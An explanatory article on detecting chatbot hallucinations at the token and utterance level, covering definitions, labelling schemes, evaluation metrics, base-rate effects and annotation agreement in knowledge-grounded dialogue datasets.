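# Token-Level and Utterance-Level Hallucination Detection in Dialogue Systems

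## The two tasks and the background they need

Hallucination detection in dialogue systems means finding content in a chatbot's reply that has no support in its source material, in the conversation or in the facts. The task has two forms. A token-level detector labels every token (a word or a piece of a word) in the reply, and so locates the runs of words at fault, known as spans. An utterance-level detector gives the whole reply one label, hallucinated or not. An utterance is one complete turn by the system, which many papers call a response.

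Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Path Hunter*, print a short exchange that serves for both tasks. The system's side asks whether the user knows the book The Witches. The user answers that Roald Dahl wrote it, and that he also wrote The Champion of the World. The system then replies: "Yes he did. He also wrote The Time Machine and The Invisible Man." Besides the conversation, the system had received two facts, each stored as a knowledge triple of subject, relation and object:

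- Charlie and the Chocolate Factory, written by, Roald Dahl
- Charlie and the Chocolate Factory, has genre, Fantasy

Neither the triples nor the user mentions the two books in the reply, both of which are by H. G. Wells. At the token level, Dziri and colleagues mark the two titles as hallucinated, which is six of the reply's 13 words. At the utterance level, the reply has a single label, hallucinated.

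### How a knowledge-grounded system produces a reply

The system in this exchange is knowledge-grounded, which means it receives facts along with the conversation and should base its reply on them. Here the facts come from a knowledge graph, a network that links entities such as people and books by relations such as "written by". Two entities and the relation between them form a triple. The conversations come from OpenDialKG, a dataset of chats between pairs of crowdworkers, mostly about films, books, music and sport, with the relevant triples attached.

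Dziri and colleagues took GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and joined the dialogue history, the triples and the human reply into one string of text. They trained the model to predict that reply token by token. In use, the model generates its own reply, picking each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The triples shift those probabilities, but the model can still follow a familiar pattern, such as "He also wrote" followed by a well-known title, instead of the supplied facts. Nothing in the procedure checks the finished reply against the triples.

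The knowledge can also be ordinary text. *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) starts from conversations in which one person asks questions and another answers using a sentence from Wikipedia. In one conversation, the questioner is afraid of sharks and asks whether the other speaker surfs. The supplied sentence defines surfing as a water sport. In the original answer, the speaker professes a love of surfing, which the definition cannot support. In the corrected answer, the speaker admits to being a bot and gives the definition instead. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents for a language model to answer from, has the same structure on a larger scale. Much of the newer work on token-level detection uses it, including *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026).

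### Faithfulness and factuality

A reply is faithful if it agrees with the knowledge and conversation supplied to the system, and factual if it agrees with the world, whatever the system received. The Dahl reply is neither, so it cannot show the difference. Suppose the system had instead replied "He also wrote The BFG". That reply would be factual, but unfaithful because neither of the two triples supports it and the user never mentioned the book.

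A correct answer can also be unfaithful to the supplied context. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, so the correct answer of 1998 is unfaithful, whereas the wrong answer of 2001 would be faithful.

In FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues define an utterance $u$ as faithful to knowledge $K$ if some non-empty subset $\Gamma$ of $K$ entails it, written $\Gamma \models u$, meaning that $u$ must be true whenever everything in $\Gamma$ is true. A single unsupported title therefore makes the whole utterance unfaithful. The dialogue history does not count as support under this definition. In the Dahl reply, "Yes he did" agrees with the user about *The Champion of the World*, a book that appears in neither triple, so the history supports those words but the supplied knowledge does not. *Neural Path Hunter* does not mark them as hallucinated.

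The label also depends on how much knowledge the reply is checked against. The wider graph around Roald Dahl contains the triple "The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl", which is why the corrected reply that Dziri and colleagues print names The BFG. That title would still be a hallucination if annotators checked it against only the two original triples. A gold label (the label in a dataset, against which researchers score a detector) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which source the annotators used.

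Unsupported content can still be true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 news articles. When a summary added information that was absent from the article, the addition was wrong more than 90% of the time. Pretrained models had the highest share of true additions even then, so the error rate is probably lower for current models, which contain far more factual knowledge. Dialogue also has more room for harmless additions than summarization. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the need for chatbots to be engaging as well as faithful.

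### Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination

In Ji and colleagues' general definition, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination adds something that can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. In one of their examples, a hotel-booking system has to describe the Pickwick Hotel, whose price range is moderate. If the system generates "high price range", the hallucination is intrinsic. If it places the hotel in San Diego, the hallucination is extrinsic, even though the location may well be correct.

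For dialogue over a knowledge graph, Dziri and colleagues narrow the definitions. An extrinsic hallucination is a span of text that matches no valid triple in the part of the graph around the conversation. An intrinsic hallucination wrongly combines entities from that part of the graph that have no direct path between them. The Time Machine and The Invisible Man are extrinsic hallucinations. If the system had replied that Roald Dahl wrote a book called Fantasy, the hallucination would have been intrinsic, because both entities occur in the supplied triples but no triple joins them. When human judges sorted GPT-2's replies, they found more extrinsic hallucinations than intrinsic ones under every method of choosing the next word. When the model always took the most probable word, 17.66% of replies contained extrinsic hallucinations and 2.00% contained intrinsic ones.

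Later papers define these terms differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, keep both terms but measure extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. By that definition, "He also wrote The BFG" is not an extrinsic hallucination for a model trained on web text, where the fact appears many times. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve "hallucination" for incorrect answers that the model gives with confidence. A reply such as "I'm not sure, but maybe he wrote The Time Machine" would then count as an expression of uncertainty, even though the supplied triples still don't support it. Only 35% of the papers in their audit of five major conferences define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The older, source-based definition remains more useful for knowledge-grounded dialogue, because replies can be checked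 against the supplied source.

### The two tasks stated formally

Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, define both tasks on the same input. Let $D = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the dialogue history, where each $x_i$ is one turn. Let $K = (t_1, \dots, t_j)$ be the supplied knowledge, here a set of triples, and let $x = (w_1, \dots, w_T)$ be the response, made up of $T$ tokens.

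- Token-level detection maps $(D, K, x)$ to a label sequence $(y_1, \dots, y_T)$, where $y_i = 1$ if token $w_i$ is hallucinated and $y_i = 0$ if it is not.
- Utterance-level detection maps $(D, K, x)$ to a single label $z$, where $z = 1$ if the response is hallucinated and $z = 0$ if it is not.

The label $z = 0$ covers generic replies as well as faithful ones. A generic reply, such as "I don't know about that", asserts nothing that a triple could support. Dziri and colleagues had their judges put such replies in a separate "generic" class, but when only two labels are available, they count as not hallucinated.

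Das and colleagues train a separate model for each task, and report that the two sometimes contradict each other on the same reply.

A token-level detector rarely outputs zeros and ones directly. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The detector gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold (0.5 in their experiments) turns the scores into flags. Consecutive flagged tokens form a span, which the program maps back to the text. Models split text into tokens differently, and one may split "Invisible" into two tokens where a human counts one word. So "six of 13" is a count of words, and the token count may differ between models.

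### Sequence labelling and the BILOU tags

Token-level detection is a case of sequence labelling, in which a program assigns a category to every item in a sequence. Neighbouring labels are related. If "The" and "Machine" are both part of a hallucinated title, "Time" between them almost certainly is too. In *Design Challenges and Misconceptions in Named Entity Recognition*, Ratinov and Roth (2009) account for this by estimating the probability of each label from the nearby words and the labels already given to the preceding words. Their paper is about finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, and hallucination detection borrows much of its method from that task.

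Part of the loan is a set of five tags called BILOU. B marks the beginning of a span of several words, I a word inside it and L its last word. O marks a word outside any span, and U a span of unit length, that is, a single word. Some papers call the same scheme BIOES, with E for end and S for single. The Dahl reply looks like this under both kinds of label:

| Word | Yes | he | did | He | also | wrote | The | Time | Machine | and | The | Invisible | Man |
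|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BILOU | O | O | O | O | O | O | B | I | L | O | B | I | L |

If the system had named Dracula instead, that one word would be tagged U. The extra tags help when two spans are adjacent. Without the "and", the binary row would show a single run of six ones, while the BILOU row would still show where one title ends and the next begins.

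Das and colleagues use BILOU for their token-level detector, while Dziri and colleagues use plain binary labels. The evidence that BILOU is easier to learn from is weaker than its reputation suggests. Ratinov and Roth compared it with BIO, a simpler scheme without the L and U tags, and BILOU scored 90.57 to BIO's 89.15 on the test set of a standard news dataset. BILOU's lead was only about half a point on a second news dataset, and BIO did slightly better on the first dataset's development set.

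### Other units, and the names papers give them

Hallucinations can also be labeled at the level of the sentence, the claim, or the whole conversation. In the Dahl reply, only the second sentence is hallucinated, so a sentence-level detector would give the two sentences different verdicts. The second sentence also makes two claims, one about each book, which a claim-level method would check separately. *OpenFActScore* (2025) applies this "atomic" style of evaluation to factuality. Other errors involve more than one reply. Ji and colleagues describe chatbots that give one name when the user asks "What is your name?" and another when the user asks "May I ask your name?". Each reply may be acceptable on its own, so finding the inconsistency requires comparing them.

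| Unit | In the Dahl exchange | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "Machine" | token-level, word-level |
| Span | "The Time Machine" | span-level, entity-level |
| Claim | Dahl wrote The Time Machine | claim-level, atomic |
| Sentence | "He also wrote ..." | sentence-level |
| Utterance | the whole reply | utterance-level, response-level, answer-level, turn-level |
| Conversation | all the turns together | dialogue-level, conversation-level |

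Papers use these terms loosely. Luo, Li and colleagues, in *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation*, divide the whole field into token-level and sentence-level work. They put HaluEval under "sentence", although the task in HaluEval's dialogue part is to judge a complete response. In RAGTruth, human annotators marked the hallucinated spans in a collection of answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes these annotations as word-level, and Furumai and colleagues use them for token-level evaluation.

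The term "token-level" needs more care when it describes the format of the labels rather than the work of the annotators. Another dataset, HalluRAG, had only sentence labels, so Furumai and colleagues marked every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. The same procedure would mark ten words in the Dahl reply instead of six, including "He", "also" and "wrote".

### Precision, recall and F1

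Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are right. Recall is the share of the actual errors that it flags. With $I$ for the set of hallucinated tokens and $\hat{I}$ for the set of flagged ones, Min and colleagues write them as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{I} \cap I|}{|\hat{I}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat{I} \cap I|}{|I|}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector with poor recall has a low F1 even if its precision is excellent.

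Suppose a detector flags only "wrote The Time Machine" in the Dahl reply. Three of the four flagged words are hallucinated, so precision is 0.75. It found three of the six hallucinated words, so recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6. Some researchers instead count whole spans and accept only exact matches. The detector would then score zero, because its one span starts a word too early and it misses the other title. Ratinov and Roth switched from scoring exact phrases to scoring tokens on one of their datasets because the annotation guidelines differed on where a name begins and ends.

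Recall is undefined for a reply without hallucinations, because there are no errors to find and the formula would divide by zero. Min and colleagues therefore score these replies separately, by the share of tokens that the detector correctly leaves unflagged.

The formulas are the same at the utterance level, but they count replies. If four of ten replies are hallucinated and a detector flags five, three of them correctly, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. The Dahl reply would count as one unit, and flagging it would be a complete success even if the detector missed The Invisible Man.

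## How the two labels are related and why their scores differ

### The any-token rule

The usual link between the two labels is the any-token rule: a response is hallucinated if at least one of its tokens is. In symbols,

$$z = \max(y_1, \dots, y_T).$$

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) uses the rule to turn RAGTruth's marked spans into labels for whole answers. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) uses it for replies that a model writes after calling an outside tool, such as a search engine. The rule also fits FaithDial's definition of a faithful utterance.

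The 13 token labels of the Dahl reply determine its response label, but the response label does not always determine the token labels. The label "not hallucinated" means that all 13 token labels are zero, while "hallucinated" fits any of the $2^{13} - 1 = 8191$ patterns with at least one positive word. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, points out that a detector can usually combine localized predictions into a response score, but needs a further localization step to get from a response verdict to spans.

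A reply should be labeled hallucinated if at least one of its tokens is, and not otherwise. When researchers train the two classifiers separately, nothing makes them follow this rule, so their labels can contradict each other, as Das and colleagues found in a small percentage of their data. Computing the reply's label from the token labels removes these contradictions, but then a single wrongly flagged token is enough to flag a reply that contains no hallucination.

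### Where the rule breaks down

The rule is exact as long as both labels cover the same errors. Often the response label covers more, or less.

Omissions are the clearest exception. Suppose a tool returns an air fare with a warning that the ticket is non-refundable, and the reply gives only the fare. Every word is supported, so every token label is zero, yet the reply could cost the traveller as much as a wrong fare would. Ivanov and colleagues call this undergeneration and give it a response label but no span. It was the most common error in their sample of real replies from small open models, occurring in 32.7% of the 2,155 hallucinated replies. If hallucination means unsupported content, an omission is not a hallucination, and a dataset needs a separate response-level label to count it. The same problem arises when a chatbot skips a step in a procedure, such as when a bank's chatbot changes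 an address without checking who is asking.

Correct entities in a wrong relation are a milder case. Suppose the supplied facts are that Dahl wrote Charlie and the Chocolate Factory and that Wells wrote The Time Machine, and the system replies "Wells wrote Charlie and the Chocolate Factory, and Dahl wrote The Time Machine". Both names, both titles and the verb are in the source, but the pairing is wrong, and swapping either the names or the titles would fix it. The any-token rule holds as long as the annotators mark something, but what they mark is close to arbitrary. If they mark only the names and a detector flags only the titles, the detector's token F1 is zero even though it found the error.

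*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a collection of human-annotated datasets for span detection, includes such mistakes in a category called misattribution. Misattribution made up 7% of the 2,524 annotated spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely. This share is approximate because another model sorted the misses and classified 64% of them as problems with the annotation rather than the detector.

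A reply can mislead by implication even when the source supports each word. If the user asks whether Dahl wrote The Time Machine and the system replies "He wrote several famous books", the reply may follow from the source and still suggest that he did. The reply is faithful under the entailment definition, but an annotator who judges it as an answer to the question might label the whole response hallucinated and then find no obvious token to mark. The closest category in Huang and Lane is overgeneralization, where a reply makes a broader claim than the evidence supports, but in that case the annotator can mark the words that overstate.

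The any-token rule is too strict about trivial errors. If the system had called Dahl "beloved" without support, the rule would give that reply the same label as the one with two misattributed novels. A severity threshold avoids this. In FaithBench, a dataset of summaries, annotators sort the spans they mark into questionable, benign and unwanted, so a benchmark could count only responses with an unwanted span as hallucinated. The any-token rule still works on the spans above the threshold, but a threshold cannot be applied to plain binary labels because they do not record severity. Shen acknowledges that the response labels derived from RAGTruth ignore severity.

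### Two detectors on one reply

Even where the rule holds, token and response scores can differ widely. For example, two detectors might flag different words in the Dahl reply. Detector A flags only "The Time Machine". It catches three of the six hallucinated words with no false alarms, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its token F1 is 0.67. Detector B flags all eight words from "wrote" onward. It catches all six hallucinated words but also flags "wrote" and "and", so its precision is 0.75, its recall is 1 and its token F1 is 0.86. At the response level, the two detectors score the same, because each flags at least one word in a hallucinated reply.

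A third detector that flagged only "Yes he did" would also classify the response correctly, but only by accident, and its token F1 would be zero.

B's lead over A also depends on the choice of token-level metric. Character F1 applies the same formula to characters instead of words, so long words count for more. It has the practical advantage that it doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the number of units that are both flagged and hallucinated by the number that are either:

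$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{I} \cap I|}{|\hat{I} \cup I|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}.$$

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), which introduces a multilingual dataset called PsiloQA, uses the character version of IoU. On a single response, IoU and F1 always rank detectors in the same order, but their averages over several responses can produce different rankings. For example, a detector with IoUs of 1 and 0 on two responses has a higher average IoU than one with 0.45 on both (0.50 versus 0.45), but a lower average F1 (0.50 versus 0.62).

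Span metrics count whole spans. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, reports exact-match span F1 and a partial version that accepts any overlap, even of one token, with a matching step to prevent double counting. Belikova and Rykov propose a third metric, Span Coverage F1, which accepts a predicted span if it lies entirely inside an annotated one. Its recall is the share of annotated spans that contain at least one predicted span.

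| Score on the Dahl reply | A: "The Time Machine" | B: "wrote" onward |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| IoU, in words | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Exact-match span F1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Partial span F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Response verdict | correct | correct |

B scores higher on overlap, lower on exact boundaries and the same on partial matches. Its single long span covers both titles but can match only one of them.

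Belikova and Rykov show how much the score depends on the metric, using real annotations. They took 376 cases from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset with several annotators per answer, in which one annotator's spans lay strictly inside the region that the others had marked. Treating the narrower spans as a prediction, they got an exact-match F1 of 0.03, a character IoU of 0.50, a character F1 of 0.61 and, by construction, a Span Coverage F1 of 1. Span Coverage F1 is their own metric, and a prediction of one character inside each annotated span also scores 1 on it, although it covers only 3.1% of the hallucinated text. They recommend reporting the metric together with an overlap score.

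The unit of annotation also affects the score. In another of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations mark characters, words, entities or sentences.

### Base rates

F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of units that are hallucinated. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

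Flagging every unit gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of units that are hallucinated. This is 0.67 when half the units are hallucinated and 0.08 when 4% are. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that flagging everything is the best strategy for a classifier that cannot tell the units apart. If it flags $c$ units out of $n$, of which $a = pn$ are hallucinated, its expected F1 is $2cp/(a+c)$, which increases with $c$. The F1 from flagging everything is therefore a sensible floor, because a detector that scores below it would have done better by flagging every unit.

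The any-token rule labels a reply positive even if only one word in a hundred is hallucinated, so the base rate is usually much higher for replies than for words. The word-level shares below are from Huang and Lane, who average them over responses, so the corresponding floors are approximate. The RAGTruth response shares are from Shen. "Zhou" is an older dataset that includes one-sentence summaries by models that predate large language models.

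| Data | Unit | Share hallucinated | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries | word | 3.0% | 0.06 |
| RAGTruth question answering | word | 4.1% | 0.08 |
| RAGTruth question answering | response | 29.6% | 0.46 |
| – GPT-4's answers only | response | 4.4% | 0.08 |
| – Llama-2-7B's answers only | response | 51.2% | 0.68 |
| Zhou summaries | word | 46.6% | 0.64 |
| Zhou summaries | response | 91% | 0.95 |

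A response F1 of 0.80 on the Zhou summaries would be worse than the score from flagging every summary, while a token F1 of 0.40 on RAGTruth's summaries would be well above the score from flagging every token. This baseline also varies with the model that wrote the answers, so the same detector can seem to get worse when the chatbot improves.

In Huang and Lane's tests, a detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain hallucinations, had a token F1 of 0.55 on the Zhou summaries and 0.05 on the RAGTruth summaries. Its average precision on the Zhou summaries was 0.47, almost exactly the share of words that are hallucinated there, so its flags were about as accurate as random ones.

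Plain accuracy has the opposite problem, because it favours detectors that flag nothing when hallucinations are rare. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), 4% of tokens were labelled as hallucinated, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been 96% accurate. The trained detectors were 95% to 96% accurate, and the best had an F1 of 0.35.

The base rate also affects the choice of threshold. Lipton and colleagues show that if a detector's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 20% of the units with a score of 0.2 are hallucinated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1. A token detector whose best F1 is 0.40 should therefore flag tokens at 0.20, and a response detector whose best F1 is 0.90 should flag responses at 0.45. Using 0.5 for both lowers the token detector's F1 more than the response detector's.

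### False alarms in long replies

The any-token rule also makes false alarms add up. If a detector wrongly flags each clean token with probability $f$, independently of the others, then the chance that a clean reply of $n$ tokens has at least one false flag is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.2% per token, the detector would flag about 7% of clean 35-word replies and about 30% of clean 180-word ones (counting one token per word). The longer length is realistic, since responses in Huang and Lane's data-to-text task, where a model describes a structured record in prose, average 182 words.

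False alarms are not independent in practice. A detector that wrongly suspects a book title will usually flag all of it. Clustering reduces the number of replies affected, because the same number of false flags falls in fewer places:

| At 0.2% of clean tokens, false flags come | 35-word replies flagged | 180-word replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| one at a time | 7% | 30% |
| in runs of three | 2% | 11% |
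| in runs of ten | 0.7% | 3.5% |

The share of 180-word replies that contain a false flag could be anywhere from 0.2% to 36%, depending on how the false flags cluster. It is 0.2% if the detector flags every word of some replies and none of the others, and 36% if no reply has more than one false flag. A per-token error rate is therefore a poor measure of how often users would see a false warning.

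Real false-flag rates can be much higher than 0.2%. The largest detector that Min and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 1.29% of tokens in clean solutions to problems from Math-500, a mathematics benchmark. If those flags were independent, about nine in ten clean 180-token solutions would contain at least one. The flags are probably clustered, so the true share should be lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the average rate alone.

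The same arithmetic also raises recall. Suppose a detector has a 50% chance of finding each of the two titles in the Dahl reply, independently. On average it finds half the hallucinated words, but it flags the reply 75% of the time, because finding either title is enough. If it tends to find both or neither, that rate falls toward 50%. Scoring whole replies instead of tokens therefore raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, and the balance between them depends on the length of the replies and the number of errors in each.

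### Balanced accuracy and AUROC

Two common metrics do not change with the base rate, as long as the detector's performance on each class stays the same. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hallucinated units that the detector flags and the share of clean units that it leaves unflagged. A detector that flags everything scores 0.5, as does one that flags nothing. On the words of the Dahl reply, detector A scores 0.75 because it flags half the hallucinated words and none of the clean ones, while detector B scores 0.86.

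AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed from a detector's scores instead of its flags, so it needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated unit scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to score clean units above hallucinated ones, as Shen's graph-based detector did on GPT-3.5's answers (0.244). If a detector outputs only yes or no, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy.

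A detector can score high on either metric and still raise many false alarms. Suppose it flags 80% of hallucinated units and 10% of clean ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.85. If half the units are hallucinated, its precision is 0.89 and its F1 is 0.84. If only 4% are hallucinated, there are 24 clean units for each hallucinated one instead of one, so precision falls to 0.25 and F1 to 0.38.

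Another weakness of token-level AUROC is that a detector can score well without locating the hallucinated tokens within a reply. Suppose all replies are the same length, 30% contain hallucinations, and one in ten tokens in those replies is hallucinated. A detector that gives every token in a hallucinated reply the same high score, and every token in a clean reply the same low score, has a token AUROC of 0.86, because most clean tokens are in clean replies and so score lower than the hallucinated tokens. Its token F1 is only 0.18, because nine in ten of the tokens it flags are clean.

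Huang and Lane chose F1 partly because several detectors they tested produce spans without comparable confidence scores. *When Models Lie, We Learn* adds average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall. Like AUROC, average precision needs no threshold, but it drops when hallucinations are rare, while AUROC does not. Das and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 for both tasks but AUROC only for utterances, so their two tasks can't be compared on AUROC.

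### Averaging, and replies with nothing to find

Corpus-wide averaging, also called micro-averaging, adds up the correct token flags, false flags and misses from all responses in a dataset and computes one F1. Per-response averaging computes an F1 for each response and takes the mean. Corpus-wide averaging gives more weight to responses with a lot of hallucinated or flagged text. For example, if one short reply has six hallucinated words and one long reply has 60, a detector that marks the long reply perfectly and misses the short one entirely has a corpus-wide F1 of 0.95. A detector that does the reverse has 0.17. The per-response average is 0.50 in both cases.

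The way scores are combined can even change a finding. Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator against the others, first using the majority's spans as the reference and then using everything anyone had marked. Between the first reference and the second, the average of the separate character IoU scores fell from 0.56 to 0.46, but the IoU calculated from pooled counts hardly changed (0.455 and 0.461).

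Clean responses cause most of the trouble. In a corpus-wide score they matter only if the detector wrongly flags something in them. In a per-response average each one needs a score of its own, even though its recall is undefined. Researchers have settled this in several ways:

- Full marks for leaving a clean response alone. *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) sets IoU to 1 when the annotation and the prediction are both empty. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, do the same with the reward they use to train a detector.
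- A yes-or-no check. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) normally correlates a detector's scores with the annotators' marks, character by character. Where there are no marks or no predictions, it checks only whether the two agree that a hallucination is present.
- Exclusion. Ivanov and colleagues compute span scores only on hallucinated replies where the model also identified the right type of error.
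- A separate score, as in Min and colleagues.

The first convention turns a token-level score into a partly response-level one. If a share $\pi$ of the responses is hallucinated, the average is

$$\pi \cdot \bar{F} + (1 - \pi) \cdot c,$$

where $\bar{F}$ is the mean F1 on hallucinated responses and $c$ is the share of clean responses with no flags at all. One false flag in a clean response costs as much as fifty.

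In a hypothetical set of ten 50-word replies, two contain ten hallucinated words each. One detector flags nothing. Another flags every hallucinated word, but also one word in each of the eight clean replies.

| Convention | Flags nothing | Finds everything, with one false flag per clean reply |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus-wide token F1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Per response, clean replies score 1 if unflagged | 0.80 | 0.20 |
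| Per response, clean replies excluded | 0 | 1.00 |
| Response-level F1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The second row reverses the ranking that the other three agree on.

The scoring of clean responses, those with no hallucinations, probably explains a large discrepancy in the literature. LettuceDetect-Large, a token-level detector trained on RAGTruth, has a span F1 of 0.644 on RAGTruth's question answering in Dong and colleagues' table and 0.833 in Huang and Lane's. The first figure is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall reported next to it (0.669 and 0.621), as expected from pooled counts. Huang and Lane average over responses, and appear to give a full score when a detector marks nothing in a clean response. On clean responses, they report a mean F1 of 0.13 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 0.67 when it reasons first, which is possible only if a clean response can score above zero. Most of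 the answers in this part of RAGTruth are clean, so this convention would raise the average considerably. Dong and colleagues also count characters where Huang and Lane count words, but that alone is unlikely to change a score by 0.19.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Belikova and Rykov treat a score as a joint property of the detector and the benchmark, and consider two scores directly comparable only if their targets, units, labels, conversion steps, metrics and data are compatible. Token-level and utterance-level scores use different units by definition, so everything else has to match as closely as possible when comparing them.

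To compare span-level and response-level scores fairly, researchers should use the same responses and check them against the same source. They should derive the response labels from the span labels by a stated rule, apply any severity threshold before the conversion, and either leave omissions out of both tasks or report them separately. They should choose the decision threshold for each level in the same way, on data not used for testing. They should also state how they average scores and what score they give a response with no hallucinations.

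Flagging everything gives a different F1 at the token level than at the response level, so each F1 score should appear next to that baseline. A token F1 of 0.60 is evidence of a useful detector if flagging every token scores 0.08. A response F1 of 0.90 is higher, but it isn't evidence of a useful detector if flagging every response scores 0.95.

A simpler way to compare how well a token-level and an utterance-level detector spot bad replies is to convert the token-level detector's flags into a verdict on each response and score both detectors on responses, as some benchmarks with span annotations do. The two can't be compared on spans, because an utterance-level detector doesn't mark any.

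## What human annotation studies found about agreement and cost

Human annotators produce the gold labels. For utterance-level labels, an annotator reads the conversation, the supplied knowledge and the reply, then marks whether the reply contains a hallucination. For token-level labels, the annotator also selects the hallucinated words.

### Two studies of dialogue

Dziri and colleagues collected both kinds of label. To label whole replies, they took 300 GPT-2 replies from each of five decoding methods (procedures for picking the next word) and had three crowdworkers judge each of the 1,500. Workers first had to get at least 80% of the test questions right. They answered either "Most definitely" or "Not at all" to whether a reply was hallucinated with respect to the supplied triples. They then classified the hallucinated replies as extrinsic, intrinsic or both, and the others as faithful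 or generic. The majority answer became the label. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement explained below, averaged 0.72 across the questions.

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the workers saw both the supplied triples and the wider graph around the main entity, but the question mentioned only the supplied triples. A title such as The BFG could therefore have received either label.

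For the token-level labels, annotators marked the hallucinated spans in 500 replies generated with greedy decoding. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.73, but Dziri and colleagues do not state whether it was calculated over words, spans or replies.

Das and colleagues ran a similar study of whole replies, using 200 from each of four decoding methods. Two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork marketplace, judged each reply, and a graduate student in computer science checked their work. The researchers rejected 21% of the tasks for poor quality and reported an alpha of 0.74 on the rest. Alpha would probably have been lower with the rejected tasks included, because careless work usually lowers agreement. At that rejection rate, a project has to collect about 127 judgements for every 100 it keeps.

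The two studies found these shares of hallucinated replies:

| Decoding method | How it picks words | Dziri and colleagues | Das and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | always the most probable token | 21.3% | 21.1% |
| Beam search | keeps several candidate replies and returns the most probable | 25.7% | 20.6% |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | at random from the likeliest tokens that together have 90% of the probability | 31.7% | 31.6% |
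| Nucleus, 0.5 | the same, with 50% | 33.0% | 36.9% |
| Top-k | at random from the 20 likeliest tokens | 40.3% | – |

In both studies, random sampling produced more hallucinations than greedy or beam search. The smaller differences are less certain because each rate is based on only 200 or 300 replies and has a margin of error of about five to seven points. That is enough to explain why Dziri and colleagues found the fewest hallucinations with greedy decoding and Das and colleagues with beam search. It could also explain why nucleus sampling did worse at 0.5 than at 0.9, even though 0.5 is the more cautious setting. All the replies came from versions of GPT-2, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

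Das and colleagues also divided the errors into eight types. The most common type with every decoding method was an unsupported entity that resembles the expected one. It accounted for 40% to 52% of the hallucinated replies, and an annotator who doesn't check the triples could easily accept it.

Agreement was higher on replies from a dataset with planted errors. At least three workers judged each of 600 replies. Alpha was 0.88 among the workers but averaged 0.76 between the workers and the labels that the program had assigned. The gap suggests either that the workers missed some of the same errors or that some of the alterations did not seem like errors.

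### What alpha measures

Two annotators who label at random will still agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the share of annotator pairs that disagree about a unit, and $D_e$ is the share that would disagree if the same labels were shuffled across all the units. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. Most of the values above are in this lower range.

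With two labels, the expected disagreement $D_e$ is approximately $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of units marked as hallucinated. The amount of disagreement behind an alpha of 0.72 therefore depends on $p$. Pairs of annotators disagree on about 13% of units when 40% are marked as hallucinated, but on only about 2% when 4% are. Raw agreement is even less informative when hallucinations are rare, since two people who each mark 4% of the words at random will agree on about 92% of them.

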